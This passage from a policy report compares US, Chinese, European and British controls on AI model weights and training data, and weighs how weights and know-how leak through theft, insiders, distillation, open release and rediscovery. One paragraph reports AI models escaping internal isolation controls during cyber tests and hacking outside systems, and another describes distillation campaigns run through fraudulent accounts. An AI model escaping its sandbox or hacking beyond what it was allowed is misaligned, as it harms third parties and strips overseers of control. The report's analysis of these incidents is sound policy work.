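China differs more from the United States on open weights. The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. The first release of a restricted model counts as an export and requires a license, which the ministry promises to grant automatically, almost as soon as the company reports the release. An American developer can post ordinary weights online without first reporting to BIS. The Chinese procedure places little burden on developers today, but it notifies officials of each release and would let them start refusing licenses.

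Leaders of Chinese laboratories said at a Shanghai conference in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. But the Asia Society thought the consensus for open weights might be less durable than these leaders believed. The government was already considering limits on model exports at about that time, and TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* warned that these could reduce open releases. The October draft is milder than the limits then under consideration.

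#### Registration in the meantime

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register the export of any technology in the draft before they transfer its ownership abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party become its owner or actual controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that have begun but not finished.

Registration requires reporting the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. The announcement does not describe it as a request for permission. DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. People abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations changed little for users.

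The trigger for a change of owner or controller seems to fit Manus closely. If the rule had existed in 2025 and the agent had met one of the technical tests, the company would probably have had to register when it moved to Singapore, months before Meta bought it.

### Training data leaving China

China controls data through a separate system under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. "Important data" means data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. "Core data" is a narrower, more sensitive class that bears directly on national security and the main supports of the economy.

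A company must pass a CAC security assessment before it sends any important data abroad. Under rules from March 2024, an ordinary company also needs the assessment for personal data if, since January 1 of the current year, it has sent abroad data on more than a million people or sensitive data, such as medical records, on more than 10,000. Smaller transfers may need a standard contract or a certificate, but non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people needs neither. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

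Data stored in China can still require the assessment if someone abroad can open it. A Chinese company with 12,000 patients' records on a server in Shanghai would normally need CAC approval before letting engineers in California read them. The same would be true of engineers in Singapore, because the Chinese system, unlike the American bulk-data rule, has no list of rival countries.

China's data-transfer rules have no separate category for training data. Companies do not have to treat data as "important" unless a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that it is. Most web text, code and expert-written exercises can therefore probably leave China without an assessment. In discussions reported in July 2026, the Commerce Ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas transfers of key data for training their models, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter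 export controls on AI models and chips*.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, the October draft would prohibit exports of a model trained on core data and require a license for one trained on important data, whatever the model's size. Like the NIH policy on genomes, the Chinese test depends on what went into the model, whereas the US Justice Department's rule depends on what someone can get out of it. Developers can apply the Chinese test only if they know which of their sources contain important data. Yuyuan Tantian mentions no minimum share of such data, so a few files in a very large training set could be enough to restrict a small, harmless model.

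### Export lists in Europe and Britain

The EU's dual-use regulation, which member states enforce, lists items such as advanced chips, encryption products and technology for intrusion software. Neither it nor the British list has an entry for the weights of general-purpose models. The EU regulation already counts emailing a listed technology abroad, or making it available electronically to someone abroad, as an export, so officials would need to add weights to the list but not change the definition of an export. The regulation also exempts technology in the public domain, as the American rules do.

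Governments can still restrict exports of unlisted items. An EU member state can require a license by telling the exporter that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, or to military use in a country under an arms embargo. It can also control unlisted items on grounds of public security. Britain has similar powers and extended its military end-use control to China in 2022. It is less clear whether the EU's military end-use control covers China, because the EU embargo comes from a 1989 political declaration that may not meet the regulation's definition of an arms embargo.

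Britain can also use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government review purchases of companies and of assets, including software, algorithms and other valuable information. The act can cover licenses too, and in July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. The government could presumably block the sale of a copy of model weights if it saw a security risk, however much compute the developer had used.

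The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to set safety requirements rather than to control exports. The act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it requires the developer to assess the dangers and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. A developer that meets these requirements may sell the weights abroad.

### Outbound investment from the EU

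On January 15, 2025, two weeks after the American outbound rule took effect, the European Commission issued Recommendation (EU) 2025/63, which asks member states to review their investors' deals in semiconductors, AI and quantum technology. The review is meant to find out whether investments let sensitive know-how leak to other countries, according to Noerr's *Strengthening the EU’s economic security*. The recommendation names no target country but encourages governments to concentrate on riskier countries (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025).

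The recommendation asked member states to review deals made since January 1, 2021, report on their progress by July 15, 2025, and report in full by June 30, 2026. It does not ban any deals. If a government finds a dangerous investment, it decides for itself whether to act and can use existing tools such as export controls, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* found no details yet of any EU-level screening mechanism.

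The Commission may be right to collect evidence before it legislates, since nobody knows how much know-how leaves Europe along with its investment. But in the meantime a French fund could buy a stake in a Chinese laboratory that Part 850 bars Americans from investing in. Critics of the American rule expect foreign investors to replace American ones in this way.

### Privacy as a ground for control

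The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts transfers of personal data to any country outside the European Economic Area. A company may send the data if the European Commission has found that the destination protects it adequately. Otherwise, the company usually has to get the recipient to agree to approved contract terms and check that local law does not prevent the recipient from following them. Britain kept most of these rules after it left the EU.

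The GDPR restricts transfers to protect the rights of the people in the data, so it is stricter than the American bulk-data rule in some cases and looser in others. It applies even to a single patient's record, and a recipient in an allied country has to meet the same standard as one in China. But truly anonymous data can be sent to China, which the American rule would not allow in bulk. A person's explicit consent can also justify some European transfers, while the American rule has no exemption for consent.

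In May 2025, Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had let staff in China access European users' data remotely without showing that the data had protection there equivalent to the EU's. The regulator did not have to prove that China had used the data for spying.

The EU's data-transfer rules apply to model weights only when the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board's opinion sets out tests for whether a model is anonymous. A frontier model that outputs people's phone numbers may therefore face transfer limits that don't apply to a better-filtered model, even if the second model is better at hacking.

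### Selling a frontier model's weights

The table applies the four systems to a developer that trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations in its home country and wants to sell a copy to an ordinary bank in Brazil. The table assumes that nobody can extract personal data from the model.

| Developer's home | Sale to the bank, December 2026 | Posting the weights online instead | How the government can step in |
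|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No license | Free | A letter requiring a license for particular exports |
| China | Registration now; a license once the draft takes effect | Registration now; an automatic license later | A notice requiring registration, or a security review if a foreigner buys the company |
| European Union | No license | Free | A national demand for a license, on grounds of end use or public security |
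| United Kingdom | No license | Free | End-use controls, or a review of the sale under the 2021 act |

Of the four systems, only China's would make this sale depend on a written technical threshold. A Chinese developer could predict most of the outcome from its own records, but not the ranking or the licensing decision. In the other three systems, the sale is lawful until an official objects, which is convenient for ordinary business but makes planning hard. Anthropic, for example, had already released its models when the Commerce letter of June 2026 arrived. China also relies on discretion. Meta had owned Manus for months when the NDRC told it to cancel the purchase, and China's written tests would not have protected Meta from that review.

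If the buyer is a Chinese company with military customers, American, British and EU rules could all restrict the sale. The American developer would need a license if the buyer was on the Entity List, the British government could use either of its powers, and an EU member state could object on grounds of public security. But officials would first have to learn about the sale, and none of these three governments requires a seller of unlisted weights to report it beforehand. China's registration system, though vague, does require advance reporting.

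Even that system may not cover a model that a Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia and sells from there. The spokesperson's test is whether technology moves from inside China to outside, and these weights were never inside China. The company's code and methods were in China, so officials could argue that it exported those, and the ministry could issue a notice requiring registration. But the draft would also grant automatic licenses for joint research that uses foreign resources.

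## How weights and data get out

The rules described so far all depend on someone who sends, sells or invests and who could ask for a license first. A rival developer can gain a great deal without any such person. An intruder can copy the weights, an employee can leave with what they know, and a customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Some developers also publish strong models, and other laboratories work out the same methods independently.

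### Theft by intruders

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied the terms most people still use to discuss weight security. It listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop: amateurs at level 1, criminal syndicates and insiders at level 3, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. According to the report, level 5 was out of reach at the time, and developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

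Laboratories publish little about how their security rates on RAND's scale. When Anthropic tightened its protections in May 2025, it aimed to withstand criminals and other non-state attackers but did not claim it could stop the most capable states, so its protections fell below level 4.

In a more recent accident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, cites OpenAI's account and adds that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organizations. The OpenAI accident is only indirect evidence about weight theft, because the models started inside the company, but it shows that barriers inside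 a leading laboratory failed against a skilled attacker.

Criminals who use AI now work fast. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuse of its Claude models, describes one group that took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and another intruder who went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill about two terabytes, so file size would do little to stop such a group unless the developer limits how fast data can leave. Developers presumably protect their weights better than these victims protected their data.

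The best-known leaks of weights came through people who had received them legitimately. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the files online. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a model made by the French developer Mistral. No leading developer appears to have announced the theft of a closed flagship model. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a victim has commercial reasons to stay quiet.

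None of the three US regimes does much about theft of weights or data. Theft is already a crime under other laws, and thieves ignore license requirements. Export controls came closest, with storage conditions under ECCN 4E091, but those applied only to copies abroad and ended when the entry was removed. The Data Security Program regulates deals, so a hospital does not violate it just because someone hacks its patient records.

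### Insiders and people who change jobs

An insider can copy a file, but most of what employees take with them is knowledge. California, where several leading American laboratories are headquartered, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who leaves may not take documents or disclose trade secrets but may use general skill and experience, and the distinction between trade secrets and general skill is hard to enforce.

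A training method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth as much to a laboratory short of chips as doubling its supply. Nobody publishes a count of transfers of such methods, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Court cases give a partial view, since they mostly concern people who copied files. The documents in the best-known case, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, described chips and data-center software, not model weights.

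The legal coverage is uneven:

- An engineer who moves to Beijing and explains an unpublished American training method there has exported technology. It would normally be EAR99 and seldom need a license.
- The Data Security Program regulates hiring itself, so it is stronger on insiders than the export rules are, but only where the job gives access to bulk personal data.
- The outbound investment rule does not stop an American from taking a senior job at a Chinese laboratory, even one paid partly in shares.

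### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation needs neither a theft nor a defector. A developer collects N prompts x and a stronger "teacher" model's answers y, and trains its own "student" model to make those answers more likely by minimizing

L = −(1/N) · Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where q is the probability that the student assigns to an answer. With enough samples, L is smallest when the student gives each answer the same probability as the teacher does. The student therefore comes to behave like the teacher on prompts of the kind in the sample. It need not resemble the teacher anywhere else, and its weights are different numbers, often fewer of them.

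Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute concerns competitors who distill those models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing systems, and Anthropic does not sell access in China.

#### What the companies reported

In a February 12, 2026, memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting around its defenses, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). The News International, quoting Reuters, adds that OpenAI linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees.

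Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports. In the September report, Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven laboratories.

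| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
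| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | None | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. Part of the increase since February may reflect better detection. Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which only selected partners can use.

These numbers are large for a fine-tuning set but small compared with pretraining data. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 151 billion tokens, about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported for V3. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost about $3.8 million, or two and a half cents per answer, compared with $300 for each expert-written problem in the earlier example.

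The computing needed to use such a collection is also modest. By the 6ND formula, one pass through those 151 billion tokens with a model the size of V3 takes

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.51 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

operations. That is below the 10²³ at which an American investor would have to notify Treasury, and 758 H100s could do it in little more than a day. Anthropic argued in February that distillation at scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for chip controls. This seems right for the base model a distiller has to start from, and for the reinforcement learning that may follow. It seems wrong for the step of learning from the collected answers.

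#### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. AsiaOne (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026) and other outlets published the results on November 17, 2026. The documents are valuable because the people who did the work wrote them. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating AI agents.

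The review shows that distillation is ordinary practice in China, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data. Government documents encourage the technique as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to use American models. The published projects are small, however. The 10,750 examples are about one for every 14,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. A published paper on multilingual data is also little evidence of how a company built its flagship model.

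#### The safeguards

Anthropic first responded in February by building classifiers that look for extraction patterns in traffic, sharing indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and verifying educational, security-research and start-up accounts more carefully. It strengthened the classifiers with the launch of Fable 5. It also now tries to trace suspicious accounts to a particular organization and act against the whole group, because when it banned accounts one at a time, resellers just opened new ones.

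Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude returns a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and since Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer change the part of the conversation that led to that reasoning. Anthropic can require identity checks when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country. The news site Aigazine reports that OpenAI has also spent a year hardening its systems, though few details are public.

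Some evidence suggests that safeguards protect the model they are applied to, but they can shift the problem to other models. Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, gave up when the safeguards degraded the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model, whose protections it judged weaker. Some laboratories also buy records of other people's conversations with American models from resellers, as Anthropic found SenseTime doing. The developer then sees only a customer asking an ordinary question, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to block than direct attacks.

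#### How far outsiders can check

The exchange counts come from Anthropic's own logs, which outsiders cannot inspect. The company attributed accounts to laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. In the Moonshot case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This is respectable evidence, but Anthropic competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against them. Fortune (2026) also reported doubts about where theft ends and industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint is awkward because the company agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books it had collected.

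The counts also include traffic that was not distillation, such as engineers using Claude for their own software work. Anthropic also found that Moonshot had silently passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training, but there were fewer training examples than requests.

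The National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI backed the accusations on September 8 in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named six companies and judged that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

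A mistake in the advisory makes it less credible. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had published V3 and R1 by January 2025, and four of the listed models came out between July and September 2025, according to release dates collected by the research group Epoch AI. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but then their dates are wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. None of this shows that the campaigns did not happen, but it suggests that the agencies did not check the details carefully.

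In September 2025, *Nature*'s news section reported that DeepSeek had denied to the journal's reviewers that R1 learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The company accepted that its web data probably contained some text written by AI.

#### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the American disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector.

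Anthropic reported that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected, but it published no figures with this claim. Some improvement is very plausible, because a model that already knows a great deal can learn a style of reasoning from a modest number of good examples. The size of the improvement matters more for policy. If a laboratory would have reached the same level on its own four weeks later, the campaigns did little more than save it money.

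Anthropic also argued that its protections against misuse do not carry over to a distilled model, which may therefore help with dangerous tasks even if the collected answers contain little about them. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a White House memorandum of April 2026 raised the same concern but also suggested that distilled models may only appear comparable "on select benchmarks". If so, the loss of safeguards matters less, because a model that only looks strong on benchmarks is less dangerous than one that is strong.

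The safeguards may eventually show whether distillation is the main cause of the narrow gap. If it is, Chinese models should fall further behind as American developers hide more of their models' reasoning. But the November rule on rented chips will slow the same laboratories at the same time, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

#### Why selling answers is not exporting weights

Suppose a reseller in Singapore sells a Shanghai laboratory two million answers from a closed American model, and the laboratory trains its own model on them. The American model's weights have not left the developer's servers. The laboratory's model has different weights, and nobody could identify any part of its file as the American model.

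A prosecutor could argue that the file is "technology" for developing the student model. This is not absurd, but most answers would then be EAR99, which the reseller could send to most companies in Shanghai without a license. It is also hard to say how many of the two million answers would amount to exporting a model, since one answer about a spreadsheet plainly does not. If the reseller posted the file for anyone to download and share, it would count as published and fall outside the export rules.

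The old entry 4E091 took account of distillation only in counting a student model's training operations, and it never covered the teacher's answers.

The Data Security Program could apply to a file of conversations if it contained health, financial or other listed data on enough Americans. An American app company that logged its users' chats and sold them to a Chinese laboratory might well break the rule. A foreign reseller generally would not, since the rule binds US persons. Part 850 does not cover these sales, because buying answers is not an investment.

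Personal and official data also went the other way when DeepSeek and Moonshot relayed their users' requests to Claude, probably without telling them. According to Anthropic, the relayed material included footage and records from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and working credentials for a Russian government database. Chinese officials concerned about "important data" leaving the country might have a stronger case against the two laboratories than the US Commerce Department does.

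#### Pending bills

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43–0 in April to advance the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, the bill that has moved furthest, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by IAPS, a policy institute. The bill had not become law by mid-November. Under it, the government would assess "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, publish a list of the attackers, and be able to sanction them or add them to the Entity List. The drafters distinguished these attacks from legitimate distillation by the models' owners.

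The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, doubts that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws can handle state-linked extraction at this scale. It supports the bill but considers the bill's definition too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. That objection seems important because a company writes its own terms and could widen a national security offense by changing them.

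In October a bipartisan group proposed a more modest bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology advise companies on defenses against distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Placing a laboratory on the Entity List would restrict its purchases of American chips, software and technology. Prompting a model would still not count as an export, as long as BIS keeps its published opinions on remote use. Sanctions that ban Americans from providing any service to the laboratory would come closer to covering prompts, though a court might have to decide whether a model's answers are "informational materials". A ban would add little where the laboratory already uses false names, so it would mainly affect identifiable resellers and the laboratory's legitimate business. As of mid-October, the US government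 had listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). China has warned of countermeasures if it does.

Diplomacy has produced little so far. When Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique and offered to act where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

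### Open release

Published weights are the only channel that outsiders can measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

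The lag is shortest on the day a model comes out and grows until the next release. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 when Moonshot published its weights. These figures show no obvious trend.

Other general measures give similar results. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January, up from three in their previous estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks models can complete.

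Open models seem to trail closed ones by more on harder or less public tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that open models trailed by four to seven months on hacking tests, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's Barry got a similar result with a newer Chinese model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train toward public tests, which would raise any model's scores on them and may raise open models' scores more. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes "perpetual catch-up", in which closed models keep making new kinds of work possible while open ones make the previous kinds cheap.

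All of these figures start from the day a closed model goes on sale. Laboratories have stronger models for weeks or months before selling them, so the lag behind the best existing models is longer.

None of the three US regimes appears to stop a developer from posting its weights for free. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, and AISI found that the safeguards on the open models it tested did little to hinder it.

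US controls on American open releases would also do little to change the gap. If BIS stopped every US developer from publishing weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still be available and the gap would still be 93 days. If China stopped its developers instead, the best open model would be Ergo and the gap would roughly double. China's October draft, which would automatically license open releases, therefore probably matters more to this channel than anything now in US law.

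### Independent rediscovery

Laboratories working on the same problem with the same published literature often find the same solutions. The clearest sign of this is how quickly the computing needed for a given ability falls. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capability index, slightly above the 147.4 scored by Grok 4, a closed model that the American company xAI had released six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 86 times as many.

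Grok 4 would have been well over the 4E091 threshold. Kimi K2.5 would have been far below it, and is even below the 10²⁵ operations at which Treasury bars American investment.

Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, and the scores have wide margins of error. The comparison also cannot separate rediscovery from distillation, because Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation. But a factor of 86 is large enough that better methods could have contributed a lot even if distillation supplied much of the rest. Rules about American weights or data cannot control a method that someone else has found. Chip controls can slow the search for such methods by limiting experiments, and the outbound rule can keep out experienced American investors.

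| Channel | Best recent evidence | Main weakness | US rules that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by intruders | Barriers inside OpenAI failed in July 2026 | Victims may not notice a theft or announce it | None directly, since the storage conditions ended with 4E091 |
| Insiders and job changes | A few court cases | Most know-how moves lawfully and leaves no record | Data Security Program, if the job gives access to bulk personal data; export controls for listed know-how or blacklisted employers |
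| Distillation | About 190 million exchanges with Claude in 2026 | The logs are private, and the effect on the resulting models is unknown | None for answers as such; Data Security Program for some conversation records |
| Open release | Best open model 93 days behind | Estimates run from about three months to ten | None for the file |
| Independent rediscovery | Similar scores with perhaps 86 times less computing | Speculative estimates, mixed up with distillation | None directly; chip controls and the outbound rule may slow it |

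### What denying the weights buys

A rival gets weights of a given ability through whichever channel delivers them first. If d is the number of days after a closed model's release, its wait is

d = min(d_sale, d_theft, d_distillation, d_open, d_rediscovery).

A rule that blocks one channel delays access only if that channel was the fastest, and only until the next fastest channel provides it. For example, if a developer would otherwise sell a copy of the weights 30 days after release, banning the sale delays the buyer only if every other channel would take longer than 30 days.

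| Situation | Wait if the sale goes ahead | Wait if officials block it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, open models 93 days behind | 30 days | 93 days | 63 days |
| Hacking ability, open models four to seven months behind | 30 days | About 120 to 210 days | About 90 to 180 days |
| China stops open releases, Ergo 177 days behind | 30 days | 177 days | 147 days |
| A spy copies the weights on day 10 | 10 days | 10 days | None |

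The open-model figures already include whatever distillation and rediscovery contribute to open models. If a rival's unpublished models are better than its open ones, the gain is smaller.

Blocking one sale delays a rival once, by a couple of months. A policy that blocks every sale keeps the rival about three months behind for as long as the gap lasts, which is a larger benefit but still much smaller than supporters of weight controls sometimes suggest. Security probably delays rivals more than licensing does. A thief who copied a model 60 days before its release would have it 153 days before an equally good open model appeared, and a license requirement would not have slowed the thief.

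How much a 93-day delay helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software flaw stops being useful to an attacker once the software's owner fixes it, so the delay may prevent a good deal of harm if companies use it to patch. Instructions for making a pathogen stay usable, so the delay reduces that risk only if people use it to work on vaccines, detection or better control of the materials.

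## What enforcement has shown

A delay of two or three months matters only if the rule behind it stops transfers. Evidence that it does can take several forms. Officials may detect violations, courts or agencies may punish them, and companies may change their behavior, for instance by turning customers away. A rival may also go without a capability it would otherwise have had. This last effect is the purpose of the controls and the hardest to demonstrate, because nobody can observe what the rival would have done without them.

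Counts of enforcement cases are easy to get, but on their own they are a poor guide to the number of violations because they also depend on the share that officials detect. Twenty cases could be every violation committed, or 1 percent of two thousand.

The share p also determines whether a penalty deters. For a large deal, the maximum civil penalty under all three US regimes is twice the deal's value, so the expected penalty outweighs the profit if

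p × 2V > mV, or p > m/2,

where V is the price and m is the fraction of it that is profit. A chip smuggler has to buy the chips first, so m might be 0.2, and a 10 percent chance of detection would be enough. Someone who sells a copy of a file has almost no costs, so m is close to 1 and the chance would have to be about 50 percent. Prison terms of up to 20 years strengthen the deterrent, but prosecutors can use them only against people they can arrest.

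### Chips

The U.S. *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) reports that 17 defendants were charged in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration. The chips were worth billions of dollars. The departments did not say how many of these cases had ended in convictions.

One case involved Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty along with its owner in October 2025. According to the Justice Department, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors alleged that others in the same network had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. Smugglers of this kind have to buy, store, relabel and ship hardware, and each step leaves evidence that investigators can find.

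The departments also reported an "eighteen-fold increase" in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration, but they gave no sums, so the figure is difficult to interpret. In April 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in a single case, and 18 times that is $5.4 billion. Either total penalties have passed $5 billion or the departments compared something narrower, such as one type of case.

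The Megaspeed case shows how slow enforcement can be even with physical goods. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, in 2024 over possible chip diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected its site with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

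BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. No charges or court filings were public by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The tracker also cites a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, saying the head of BIS had permitted it. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

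The clearest effect in this case came long before any penalty, when a request for records was apparently enough to make Nvidia drop a customer. A similar request could work with a developer that sells model weights, since it would also have a reputation and a large legitimate business to protect, but it would not work with someone who steals weights.

### Software and stolen documents

BIS never enforced the entry on model weights. The June 2026 order against Anthropic got immediate compliance, but only because one American company held the weights and could switch off the service.

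A case about chip-design software is a better precedent for files. In July 2025 the American company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The sales continued until 2021, although the university had been on the Entity List since 2015. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had used another name for the university, and university staff downloaded software and technology from Cadence's portals.

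The Cadence case shows that the government can punish the export of something that is only information, and can fine the exporter heavily. But Cadence left an unusually long trail of evidence, because it sold hardware and software to the same customer for years, supported the products and recorded the downloads. A developer that sold a model once would leave a contract and a transfer log at most. The case also took four years to settle after the last sale, and by then a model from 2021 would have been of little interest.

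Prosecutors have preferred to use trade-secret law against people who take information without permission. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

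The indictment describes a fairly simple method. Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. In late December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. It then searched his network history and discovered the full extent of the uploads, the first of which were about 19 months old. The discovery took this long even though Google is among the best-defended companies in the world and was protecting its own property.

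In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. On August 20 the judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that it did not prove Ding intentionally colluded with the Chinese government, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

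Trade-secret law suits this kind of case because prosecutors can win without showing that the information was on a control list or that its export needed a license. They have to show that it was valuable, that the owner tried to keep it secret and that the defendant meant to profit from taking it. The weights of a closed model would easily meet the first two requirements. The espionage charge is harder to prove because it depends on the defendant's intentions toward a foreign government, and an engineer who wants to make money in China may have no such intentions.

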